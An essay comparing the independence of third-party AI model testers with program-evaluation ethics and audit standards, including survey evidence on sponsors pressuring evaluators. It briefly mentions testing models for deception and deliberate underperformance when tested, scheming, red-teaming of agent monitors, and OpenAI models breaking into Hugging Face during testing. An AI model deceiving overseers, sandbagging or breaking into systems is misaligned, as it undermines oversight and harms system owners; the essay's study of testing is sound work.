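# Independence of third-party AI model testers, judged by the standards of the evaluation profession

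## Program evaluators and third-party model testers: who they are and how they work

Program evaluation is the systematic judgement of the merit, worth or effects of a program, policy or product. Evaluators work for governments, aid agencies, foundations and school systems, and have their own associations, journals and ethical codes. Third-party testers of AI models do a similar job in a much younger field. They are organisations outside the frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They check those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before public release. In both fields, the evaluator usually depends on someone with a stake in the findings, so readers have to decide how much to trust a favourable finding when an unfavourable one might have harmed the evaluator's interests.

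CalMatters reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that policymakers, led by California, are turning to a new class of professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that the developers Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work while doubts remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. Program evaluators have faced doubts about their own independence for decades. The American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles For Evaluators*, which date from 1994, and research on how clients distort findings offer a basis for judging AI testers.

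### How a program evaluation works

Suppose a labour ministry runs a training scheme for unemployed adults and wants to know whether it gets people into work. The scheme is the evaluand, the profession's word for whatever is being evaluated. The American Evaluation Association gives programs, products and performance as examples, so an AI model fits the definition. The ministry is the commissioner because it orders and pays for the evaluation. The evaluator is internal if the ministry uses its own research unit, and external if it hires a university team or a consultancy.

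An external team would first agree with the ministry on the questions, budget, deadline and data. Some trainees would have found jobs anyway, so the team would look for a comparison group, perhaps people who applied but lost a lottery for places, and compare the two groups' employment a year later. It might also interview trainers and dropouts. Then it would send the ministry a draft for comment and write the final report. The ministry is involved in nearly every step. It holds the enrolment records, reads the draft first, may decide whether anyone else reads the report, and will hire evaluators again next year.

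A study in the scheme's first months that leads the trainers to move interview practice from week ten to week two is formative, meaning that it helps people improve something they are still building. A study that helps parliament decide whether to renew the funding is summative, meaning that it judges the scheme for others. The philosopher Michael Scriven set out these terms in his 1967 essay *The Methodology of Evaluation*. He was responding to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who had argued that evaluation does more good while a course can still be changed than when it is already on the market. Scriven disagreed, and described formative evaluation as much the same activity at an earlier stage, a judgement of how well an intermediate version performs. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* continues the argument over the two terms. The difference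 matters a good deal for independence because a summative evaluator has readers who did not see the work being done, whereas a formative evaluator can work closely with the staff and report only to them without misleading anyone.

### What third-party testers do

Third-party testers may evaluate a model, the safeguards around it, or the developer's written argument that the model is safe. The developer usually commissions the work. Testing before release serves both of Scriven's purposes, formative and summative, because the developer can still fix the model, and the public will later read a summary of the results in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risks) and may take it as a verdict.

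OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's external testing into independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about what a model can do. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the newer of two checkpoints (saved versions) of an unreleased model on four sets of questions, with the model's reasoning effort turned up. Some questions ask the model to pick every correct answer from a list, while others need a written answer, which SecureBio scores against a rubric. The topics range from general biology to practical troubleshooting with biological agents that someone could turn into weapons. The checkpoint outscored every other model SecureBio had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test,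 which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work and was developed with the help of 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Several models had already outscored most human virologists on the test in 2025.

Other independent evaluations examine a model's behavior, such as whether it deceives its operators or deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. OpenAI has let some testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because such underperformance may not be visible anywhere else. It has also given cybersecurity and biology testers versions of a model with and without safety mitigations, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

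In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders review its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking. It did the retraining itself and, over several weeks, sent outside reviewers its results and the details of its approach. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the work, which is plausible, but reviewers in this position see only what the developer chose to run and share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concedes that a methodology review cannot catch errors that arise only when a test is run.

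Expert probing is the form of outside testing that requires the least independence. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refused no requests. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI included their survey answers in its own assessment and wrote the conclusion itself.

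The Frontier Model Forum has a parallel scheme, organised by purpose. Outsiders may confirm a developer's work by repeating or reviewing it, test its robustness by applying different methods, or supplement a developer's staff with skills they lack. The Forum says supplementing is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or capacity. "External testing" in a system card may mean any of these, so a reader needs to know who chose the method and who drew the conclusion before giving the phrase much weight.

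### The main organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, which it describes as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives (*About Apollo*). It announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It also set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with a monitor for AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). SecureBio works on biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds open tools for examining how models behave.

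Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, runs simulated cyberattacks by and against AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it, as Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. It has raised $80 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*.

The UK and US governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for misuse and misaligned behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, focuses on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

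### How outside access grew

The first tests were small. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources unaided. ARC put the model in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC found the model ineffective at the task. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have access to the version that OpenAI released.

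ARC's evaluation team became METR in December 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its tests of these models were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a release.

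Developers then gave outside testers less access. METR's dated list, *Evaluation reports*, has no entries between March 2023, when it covered GPT-4 and Claude, and August 2024, when it covered GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. Through the first half of 2024, there were few publicly known cases of a developer letting outsiders run serious tests before release. Google was a partial exception. It let a small set of outside groups test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, allowed them to turn the safety filters down or off, and paid them for their time. Some of the obstacles were practical. Anthropic said working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its staff.

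Testing arrangements became more regular from August 2024, when the US government announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. Later in 2024, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. For 2025, METR lists six reports in partnership with a developer, the last in November. It lists three more with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving pre-release snapshots of a model to both the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Within about a year, pre-release testing had gone from rare to nearly routine at the two companies that did most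 of it.

In 2026 some third-party testing moved inside the AI companies. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and that in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research argued in September that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, and called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI began such a pilot in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the terms as much more restrictive than the company's chief executive had promised.

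### Money, time, publication and goodwill

Access has grown, but largely on the developers' terms, and four pressures bear on the testers who accept it.

Money is the most familiar tie between testers and developers. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either in cash or as credit for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses what it calls significant free tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, conceded in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as one example. A tester that refuses cash but relies on free access for its everyday research still has a tie to developers,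 because it could lose that access.

Testers told Axios that the time outsiders have to test a model before its release had in some cases shrunk from weeks to days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and usage caps rule out large experiments.

Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's testers may publish independently, but only after a company review that can lead to redactions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September 2026 for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

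Developers have no general duty to give third-party testers access before a release. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. If he is right, even a tester that refuses all payment could be in a weak position to complain about other matters.

### How far the comparison holds

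The labour ministry and the AI developer have much the same relationship with their evaluators. Each is responsible for what is being evaluated, controls the information the evaluator needs, often pays for the evaluation, and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Model testers can therefore learn from a profession that grew up around ministries. Other industries also offer precedents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from many institutions, compares AI unfavourably with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains.

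Testers depend on the developer for access more than program evaluators depend on the ministry. If the ministry withheld its records, a determined evaluator could still find former trainees and ask them how they fared, but nobody outside a developer can study an unreleased model without permission. METR could examine DeepSeek's models uninvited only because their weights were public.

The comparison between program evaluators and model testers is weaker on timing, because models change far faster than programs. A training scheme stays roughly the same for a year or more, long enough for an evaluator to design a study, follow participants and write up the results. By contrast, a recruitment notice, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, described a job running evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks" on models from the major developers. A tester may finish work on one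 checkpoint and find that the company has released another, as ARC did with GPT-4. Testers therefore have to work somewhat quickly, and a short testing window is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

The comparison between program evaluators and model testers also fits less well on publication. Program evaluators expect to share their findings with the people affected, within the limits of confidentiality. In model testing, a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or of how a tester got past its safeguards, could help someone do harm. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about documents that describe safeguards in detail, and the point is fair. But a developer could cite the same risk to withhold a passage that is only embarrassing, and someone who sees only the published report cannot tell whether a passage was left out for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

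## What the evaluation profession requires of an independent evaluator

No single code governs program evaluators. In the United States, the American Evaluation Association publishes principles for how evaluators should behave, and a separate committee publishes standards for the quality of evaluations. UN agencies and development banks have rules for their own evaluation offices. Government auditors, who often examine the same programs, have a detailed list of threats to independence. These documents have enough in common to supply six questions that a reader can ask any evaluator, including one who tests AI models.

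### The American Evaluation Association's principles

The American Evaluation Association groups its guidance under five principles, lettered A to E: systematic inquiry, competence, integrity, respect for people, and common good and equity. Numbered statements under each principle describe what evaluators should do. The association last updated the text in 2025, and several differences from the 2004 edition are relevant to independence.

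Statement C.2 covers conflicts of interest, which are ties that could bias an evaluator or that a reasonable outsider would think could do so. Evaluators should disclose actual, perceived and potential conflicts before they accept a commission, and manage them afterwards. For example, a consultant who wants to evaluate the labour ministry's training scheme has an actual conflict if she owns shares in the company that runs the courses. If her brother works there but has no say over the scheme, the conflict is perceived, because others could doubt that she is free to criticise the scheme even if she feels she is. If she plans to bid for the ministry's next contract, the conflict is potential. If she tells the ministry at the start, it can choose to hire someone else.

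In 2004 the American Evaluation Association asked evaluators who took a job despite a conflict of interest to describe it in the report. The 2025 text includes only a general duty to be transparent with people who have a stake in the evaluation. This looks like a step back because, while the ministry may well have known about the consultant's plans already, the members of parliament who read her report probably did not.

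The association has also loosened its wording on funding disclosure. The 2004 edition called for evaluators to disclose all sources of financial support. Statement C.7 now calls for only the relevant ones, so the evaluator decides which funders a reader needs to know about. It also calls for evaluators to disclose who requested the study, because that may not be the body that paid for it. For example, a foundation might fund an evaluation of the training scheme at the request of the company that runs the courses. A reader who knew only about the foundation would miss the tie to the company, which is more important.

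Evaluators make clear the limitations of their approach, findings and recommendations (A.4), record changes to the original plan and explain how these could affect the results (C.3). If the ministry cuts the follow-up period from a year to three months, the evaluator should warn readers that the report cannot show whether trainees kept their jobs beyond three months. A model tester who planned on two weeks of access and got four days should give readers a similar warning.

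Under Statement C.6, an evaluator who thinks a procedure could produce misleading conclusions should explain the concern and try to resolve it, consult colleagues if it persists, and decline the evaluation if the procedure would compromise the findings. In 2004 the association also listed options for evaluators who could not refuse: they could take the matter to someone more senior, attach a dissenting letter or appendix, or decline to sign the final document. The current text has no such list. One would still be useful, because an evaluator halfway through a contract may not be able to afford to withdraw.

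Under Statement E.4, evaluators should share data and findings with everyone who has an interest in the evaluation, in ways "consistent with confidentiality agreements". The 2004 edition mentioned honouring promises of confidentiality in a sentence about respecting people, so it most naturally meant promises made to interviewees. The new phrase can also cover a contract with the client. Read literally, E.4 could allow an evaluator who signs a broad non-disclosure agreement to keep nearly everything from the public. Other statements, such as C.5 on sharing findings transparently, favour disclosure, and the association accepts that its principles may conflict.

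In 1995, the evaluation theorist Ernest House warned about evaluators who mean well but misunderstand their duty. IPDET's *Evaluation Ethics, Politics, Standards, and Guiding Principles* (2007), a chapter from a training handbook for development evaluators, summarises his argument. House used "clientism" for the belief that whatever the client asks for is ethically right, and "contractualism" for the belief that an evaluator must follow the contract even when this harms the public. Contractualism is more relevant to model testers, who can honour every term of a non-disclosure agreement and still leave the public with a false impression.

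### Standards for evaluations and evaluation offices

The Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation (JCSEE), a coalition of professional associations, publishes the *Program Evaluation Standards*, which Americans can use to judge the quality of an evaluation rather than the conduct of the evaluator. The committee published the third edition in 2010, after reviews, field trials and hearings that involved more than 400 people. According to the American Evaluation Association's *The Program Evaluation Standards*, the association supports the committee's work but has not formally adopted the standards.

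Under standard P6, an evaluation should openly identify and address real or perceived conflicts of interest, though the committee does not treat every conflict as a reason to stop. Under standard P2, the agreement between evaluator and client should make each side's obligations explicit. In an earlier edition, which the Federal Railroad Administration reproduces, the committee wanted the parties to agree in writing on what they would do, how, and when. The best time to settle who may publish the findings is before either side knows whom they will favour. Standard E3 encourages sponsors and evaluators to have outsiders evaluate the evaluation itself, which the profession calls external metaevaluation.

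*Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016), published by the United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of the UN system's evaluation units, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Behavioural independence means that evaluators can work without undue influence and express their assessment freely without risking their careers. Organisational independence, also called structural independence, depends on the evaluation office's place in the agency. The office should be separate from management, set its own agenda, have enough money, and report directly to the governing body or the executive head. Its head should be able to publish reports without undue influence.

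UNEG also expects agencies to make evaluation reports public. It allows exceptions, for example to protect people's private information, but the governing body must agree on the conditions for them in advance. This rule would suit AI testing too. A developer and a tester could agree beforehand to leave details of how to make a pathogen out of the report but include poor test scores.

UN rules on conflicts of interest cover evaluators' expected future work as well as their past work. Under UNEG's norm on impartiality, nobody should evaluate a policy or program that they helped to design or manage, or expect to manage soon. UNDP, the UN's development programme, tells its offices to ensure that evaluators will not provide them with any service in the immediate future, even on an unrelated subject. *Ethical Guidelines for Evaluation*, written for UNEG by Duffy, Tordjman-Nebe and colleagues (2020),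 adds that evaluators should not assess an organisation that is likely to hire them soon. Few regular model testers could satisfy UNDP's rule, since a tester who examines one model usually hopes to examine the next.

Duffy and colleagues also distinguish independence from impartiality. An evaluator is independent if nobody outside interferes with her work, and impartial if she has no bias towards the thing she is evaluating. UNEG recommends that people with strong professional opinions on the subject advise an evaluation team rather than join it. This is awkward for AI testing, where some of the most skilled organisations exist because their founders worry about dangerous AI. Such a tester may be free of the developer's influence and still lean towards alarming interpretations, so readers need to see its methods as well as its list of funders.

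Under the same guidelines, staff of the organization being evaluated should give evaluators honest and full information and refrain from pressuring them. Duffy and colleagues warn that powerful parties may invoke the principle of doing no harm to steer evaluators away from uncomfortable facts. An AI developer might similarly cite safety to cut an embarrassing passage.

The development banks have defined institutional independence in the most detail. Their Evaluation Cooperation Group brings together the heads of evaluation at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other public lenders. In 2003 it adopted a framework with four dimensions, which its *Template for Assessing the Independence of Evaluation Organizations* turns into a checklist. Organisational independence concerns where the evaluation office sits in the bank and whom it reports to. Behavioural independence concerns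 whether the office has issued strong, uncompromising reports. Protection from outside interference covers the design, timing and funding of studies, as well as the evaluators' judgements and jobs. Avoidance of conflicts of interest covers personal ties, such as investments, relatives, past responsibilities and job applications.

Separating the dimensions is useful because an evaluator can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a well-protected office may still write timid reports.

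The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Good Practice Standards on Independence of International Financial Institutions' Central Evaluation Departments* (2010) give the practical rules. A bank's governing board appoints the head of evaluation, approves her budget, and is the only body that can dismiss her. After her term she cannot take another staff job in the bank, so she has no reason to please a future boss there. Managers may review and comment on a report before it goes to the board, but they cannot block it or restrict its contents. Evaluators have unrestricted access to the bank's staff and records during an evaluation.

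Evaluators at lenders such as the IMF are employees of the institution they evaluate. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance* explains that independence at these lenders means that evaluators neither report to the head of the organisation nor belong to its management. An outside consultant whom a program manager hires, pays and can drop may well be less independent than an in-house office that answers to the board. For a model tester, it therefore matters who inside the developer controls the contract.

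The banks make exceptions for private business. They may withhold individual reports to protect a client company's confidentiality, and may restrict evaluators' access to some clients where contact could harm the bank's financial interests or raise the risk of a lawsuit. They should report each year how many times they restricted access. AI developers could easily do something similar by publishing how many passages they removed from testers' reports and why.

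### Threats to independence in government auditing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal spending and programs for Congress. It also writes the standards for government auditors, known as the Yellow Book, which list seven threats to an auditor's independence. All seven have plausible counterparts in model testing.

| Threat | Source of the bias | Hypothetical example from model testing |
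|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor has a financial or other interest in the outcome | A tester needs the developer's free credits for its other research |
| Self-review | The auditor judges work that it did earlier | A tester assesses safeguards that it helped to design |
| Bias | The auditor has political, ideological or social convictions about the subject | A tester's director campaigns for a ban on the kind of model under test |
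| Familiarity | The auditor has a close or long relationship with the other side's staff | A tester's lead researcher spent years on the developer's safety team |
| Undue influence | Someone outside the audit organisation applies pressure | A developer hints that a critical report will end early access |
| Management participation | The auditor takes on management's role | A tester decides for the developer whether a model is ready for release |
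| Structural | The audit organisation's place in government ties it to the body under audit | A public testing institute answers to a minister who promotes the AI industry |

Under GAO's *Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards Conceptual Framework for Independence*, an auditor who finds a significant threat to independence applies a safeguard, such as moving a colleague with a family tie off the team. She then judges whether the safeguard has removed the threat or reduced it to an acceptable level. If it has, she documents the threat and the safeguard and continues, but otherwise she must not proceed.

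An auditor has to decide whether the remedy for a conflict of interest worked, which is stricter than the American Evaluation Association's instruction to disclose and manage conflicts. If a tester depends on free access to a developer's models, disclosing the dependence helps readers, but the tester still has as much to lose. A safeguard would have to change the tester's position, for instance by guaranteeing that its research access will continue whatever it reports.

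### Six tests of independence

The norms above yield six tests, which apply to the labour ministry's evaluator and the model tester alike.

Disclosure of ties comes first because readers need it to judge everything else. The main sources are the American Evaluation Association's C.2 and C.7 and the Joint Committee's P6. USAID's *Sample Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024), from what was then the US foreign aid agency, is a good guide to how much to disclose. Each member of an external team signs a statement covering any facts that could lead reasonable third parties to doubt the evaluator's independence. The firm evaluating the training scheme passes only if its report names the ministry as the funder and mentions the firm's two other ministry contracts, even though they concern other subjects. A model tester fails if it announces that it takes no cash from developers but does not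 mention free use of their models.

Control of design means choosing the questions, methods and timing. The Evaluation Cooperation Group looks for evaluators who can do this without interference from management. Consultation is fine, and the American Evaluation Association's A.2 encourages it. The ministry's evaluators pass if they hear its suggestions and then add a question about dropouts that it would have preferred to avoid, but they fail if the ministry can remove the question. Access belongs under this test too, since a team that cannot obtain the records cannot carry out the study it designed. Pressure at this stage can be subtle. IPDET describes clients who steer evaluators towards less sensitive questions, leave certain people out of interviews, or cut field visits short for lack of time. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments would fail this test, because OpenAI ran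 the experiments itself and was free to reject their recommendations.

An evaluator controls the report if the client can suggest corrections but cannot veto it. This follows the banks' rule that managers may comment on a report but don't have to approve it, and UNEG's norm that evaluators publish without undue influence. For example, the evaluators pass if the ministry has three weeks to point out factual errors and protect trainees' names, and the evaluators then decide on the text. If publication needs the ministry's approval, they fail even if the ministry has never refused, because they may have softened the draft to avoid a refusal. Where some findings must stay secret, a tester can still pass if both sides agreed beforehand on the grounds for removing them and the published report shows where findings were removed.

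Freedom to decline comes from the American Evaluation Association's C.6, and the Yellow Book has an equivalent rule against proceeding when safeguards fail. Evaluators must keep this freedom after they sign the contract. Suppose the ministry insists, midway through the study, on comparing its trainees with people who never looked for work. The evaluators pass if their contract lets them withdraw and explain why in public, but fail if they can leave only in silence while the ministry keeps naming them as its independent evaluators. A firm that earns most of its income from the ministry may be unable to afford to withdraw, even if it has the right to.

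The development banks protect evaluators from reprisal with a rule that staff should not suffer for the judgements they report, and UNEG has a similar norm about careers. Both were written for employees, and outside contractors have much less protection. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, raises the concern that a negative report will jeopardise future contracts, and surveys of evaluators have measured how common such pressure is. The ministry's evaluators would pass if they had a five-year contract that the ministry could not end because of their findings, but not if the manager of the training scheme chose the evaluator afresh each year. Lawrence Chan's remark that model testers have to stay on developers' good side describes a failure of this kind.

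An independent evaluator must be competent, because one who cannot check the client's evidence has to take the client's word for it. The American Evaluation Association's principle B.1 requires a team to have the skills and experience for the job, and the Joint Committee's standard U1 calls for qualified people with credibility. For example, a team evaluating a ministry's scheme meets this requirement if it includes someone who can rebuild the scheme's employment figures from the raw records, but not if it copies the ministry's summary tables because nobody on the team can analyse those records. Competency frameworks for evaluators list the skills in detail, but what counts as competence in testing a frontier model is much less settled.

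How much each test matters depends on the purpose of the work. The tester's control of the report, for instance, is essential in a summative study but matters little in a formative one. A tester cannot make up for failing one test by passing another. A very skilled tester whose report needs the developer's approval can still publish only the favorable results.

### Norms without penalties

The evaluation profession has little power to enforce these requirements. The American Evaluation Association says the statements under its principles are not rules for sanctioning violators. Most evaluators need no licence to practise, so the profession cannot stop them from working by revoking one. The evaluator also has the main responsibility for raising ethical matters with the client, and the client may decline to discuss them.

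The UN's position on enforcement is slightly stronger. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines have no formal enforcement mechanism, but suggest that agencies use existing staff rules to discipline unethical behaviour. The development banks can do more, because their boards control the appointments and budgets on which independence depends. The American principles set out what a conscientious evaluator ought to do, and she can cite them when a client pressures her, but they are not evidence that evaluators generally behave this way.

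### Whether financial audit is a better model

The evaluation profession is weakly policed compared with accounting, which has licences, regulators and courts, so a critic could reasonably ask why AI testers should learn from it. Under GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), government audit organisations had until December 15, 2025 to set up a quality management system, and have another year to evaluate it. The standards also cover peer review, in which outside auditors check an organisation's work. Private accountants face lawsuits. CPAI's *Auditor Independence Threats and Malpractice Claims*, a page from an insurance programme for accountants, reports that familiarity, self-interest and self-review are the most common threats in claims, and that juries tend to hold a firm more liable when someone alleges misconduct. An insurer has an interest in stressing such risks,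 but an evaluator who slants a report rarely has to worry about a jury.

The usual reply is that auditors and evaluators answer different questions. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against existing accounting rules. Applying them takes judgement, but the rules already define terms such as revenue. UNEG likewise treats audit as separate from evaluation, concerned with management controls, reliable information and compliance with rules. Evaluators judge merit, and often have to work out with the parties what would count as success. The labour ministry might be content if trainees found any job, while the trainees might want better pay. IPDET lists the definition of success or failure among the questions that evaluators, clients and others commonly dispute.

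Model testers' work is mostly closer to evaluation than to audit. They can measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but there is no accepted standard for which score makes a model too dangerous to release, or for how much testing is enough to rule a danger out. A tester who declared a model "compliant", as an auditor might, would suggest a precision that the field does not have. Audit fits better where a developer has made a specific promise, such as running certain tests before every release, because an outsider can check whether the developer kept it.

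Testers cannot copy the auditor's verdict, for the reason given in the reply, but that is a much weaker reason to exempt them from the auditor's strict independence rules. The Yellow Book also covers performance audits, which can assess whether a public program achieves its aims, so auditors already follow such rules when they judge merit. The Evaluation Cooperation Group drew much of its template from auditing and accounting standards, including GAO's, and the banks' evaluators have used it since 2003. If anything, evaluators need these rules more than financial auditors do, because a client can pressure them over the choice of criteria as well as the findings.

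Financial audit also shares a weakness with model testing, because companies generally choose and pay their own auditors. Copying audit wholesale would leave testers dependent on developers. It would be better to adopt evaluation's account of what an independent judgement of merit requires, and to add audit's duty to stop when safeguards fail and its regular outside checks on those who judge.

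## Evidence that clients and sponsors change evaluation findings

Research on actual evaluations can show how often clients pressure evaluators and whether the pressure works, which codes of ethics cannot. Some researchers have asked evaluators, and more recently clients, what happened in their own projects. Others have collected finished evaluations and checked whether the reported results are better when a program's developers were involved in the study.

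### What evaluators report

For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, asking whether a key stakeholder had ever pressed them to misrepresent findings. About 37% replied. Morris (2009) gives the number of replies as 940 in a conference paper with the same title.

Of the evaluators who replied, 42% had faced pressure to misrepresent findings, and 70% of them had faced it more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative, than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40% of episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew they were asking for misrepresentation. In many of the others, the stakeholder may honestly have thought the draft was too harsh.

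People who had faced pressure may have been more likely to reply, so 42% could be too high for the membership as a whole. But even if none of the people who didn't reply had ever faced pressure, about 400 of the 2,500 had. The 42% also counts people who faced pressure at any point in their careers, not the share of evaluations that clients tried to influence.

Respondents thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. Morris and Clark infer that most incidents end reasonably well, if not ideally. This may be too optimistic, because the evaluators were judging their own conduct, and one who had convinced herself that softer wording was justified might not count it as misrepresentation. Respondents were least satisfied with the outcome when someone had changed a report without their consent.

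European surveys had similar results. *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) reports that about half of evaluators in Switzerland had experienced pressure, and that it was more common in summative evaluations than in formative ones. This is unsurprising, since a summative report has outside readers whom the client may want to impress. In Germany, Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (2011) found that attempts at influence were frequent but usually subtle, and often changed what the evaluator did.

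In *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017), Lyn Pleger and colleagues compared surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the person who commissioned the evaluation was the main source of pressure. Two of the researchers wrote in *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016) that commissioners' requests ranged from changes of wording, often to make a passage sound more positive, to deliberate misinterpretation of results. Among evaluators who had faced pressure, 49% in Germany and 90% in Switzerland had faced it more than once. The surveys were separate projects, so they are better evidence of a shared problem than of differences between the countries.

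### Where pressure has most effect

For *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, wrote to 357 academics to ask about pressure at each stage of a project. Most of them had recently evaluated policies for the UK government, and 204 (57%) replied. The group asked who had set the research questions, how closely officials had supervised the work, and whether officials had requested substantial changes to the draft, meaning changes that affected the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. It then compared the answers with whether the final report supported the policy.

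| What happened | Number of researchers | Share whose report supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Government set the research questions | 80 | 50% |
| Government and researchers set them together | 44 | 57% |
| Researchers set them alone | 43 | 23% |
| Government requested no substantial changes to the draft | 80 | 46% |
| Government requested changes and the two sides compromised | 58 | 52% |
| Government requested changes and the researchers made them | 13 | 15% |
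| Government requested changes and the researchers refused | 4 | 50% |

Only the choice of questions had a statistically significant link with the result. Reports were about half as likely to support the policy when the researchers had chosen the questions themselves. One respondent wrote that officials had not allowed a comparison with a realistic control group, which left the answer "not worth having". Another said civil servants had replaced the whole sample of case studies, so that people sympathetic to the policy were more likely to appear in it. Both interventions could bias a report without the researcher writing anything untrue. The link between the choice of questions and the result may not be entirely causal, because departments may specify the questions most closely for policies that were likely to do well anyway.

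Officials asked 52% of the researchers for at least one substantial change to their drafts, and about three-quarters of those who received a request reached a compromise. Yet these requests had no clear link with how favourable the report was. The LSE group concludes that academics mostly conceded cosmetic points but not important ones.

Another possible explanation is that the reports officials tried to change were harsher than average to begin with, which is likely, since officials have most reason to object to critical drafts. If so, comparing finished reports would hide much of the softening. A report can also stay critical overall while losing its most damaging passage. One official insisted on an analysis because he expected it to flatter the program, then wanted it removed when it did not. His team phoned and emailed the researcher four or five times a day. The researcher refused to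 delete the analysis, but it disappeared from the executive summary, the part busy readers are most likely to see.

Pressure also depended on which officials were involved. Respondents often described the department's research managers as allies who defended the integrity of the work. Policy officials were harder to deal with, and some researchers had to present critical findings to steering groups that included people whose jobs depended on the program. The LSE group expects pressure to be far stronger where no research managers stand between evaluators and politicians.

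The study has two main limits. It covers only academics, because researchers at commercial firms did not answer the group's early approaches, and a consultancy that depends on government contracts may find it harder to refuse a sponsor's requests. Academics also have a professional interest in appearing to resist pressure, whether or not they do. The group found little sign of "docility", its term for researchers giving the sponsor what it wants without being asked, but a survey about pressure is poorly suited to detecting researchers who comply before anyone pressures them.

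### What clients admit to

Evaluators could be oversensitive, and clients are entitled to correct mistakes. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be open to feedback like anyone else. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn therefore asked clients in the United States about their own behaviour (*Don't you forget about me*, 2023). They separated constructive influence, such as supplying data early or discussing methods, from destructive influence, which distorts the findings or delays the work.

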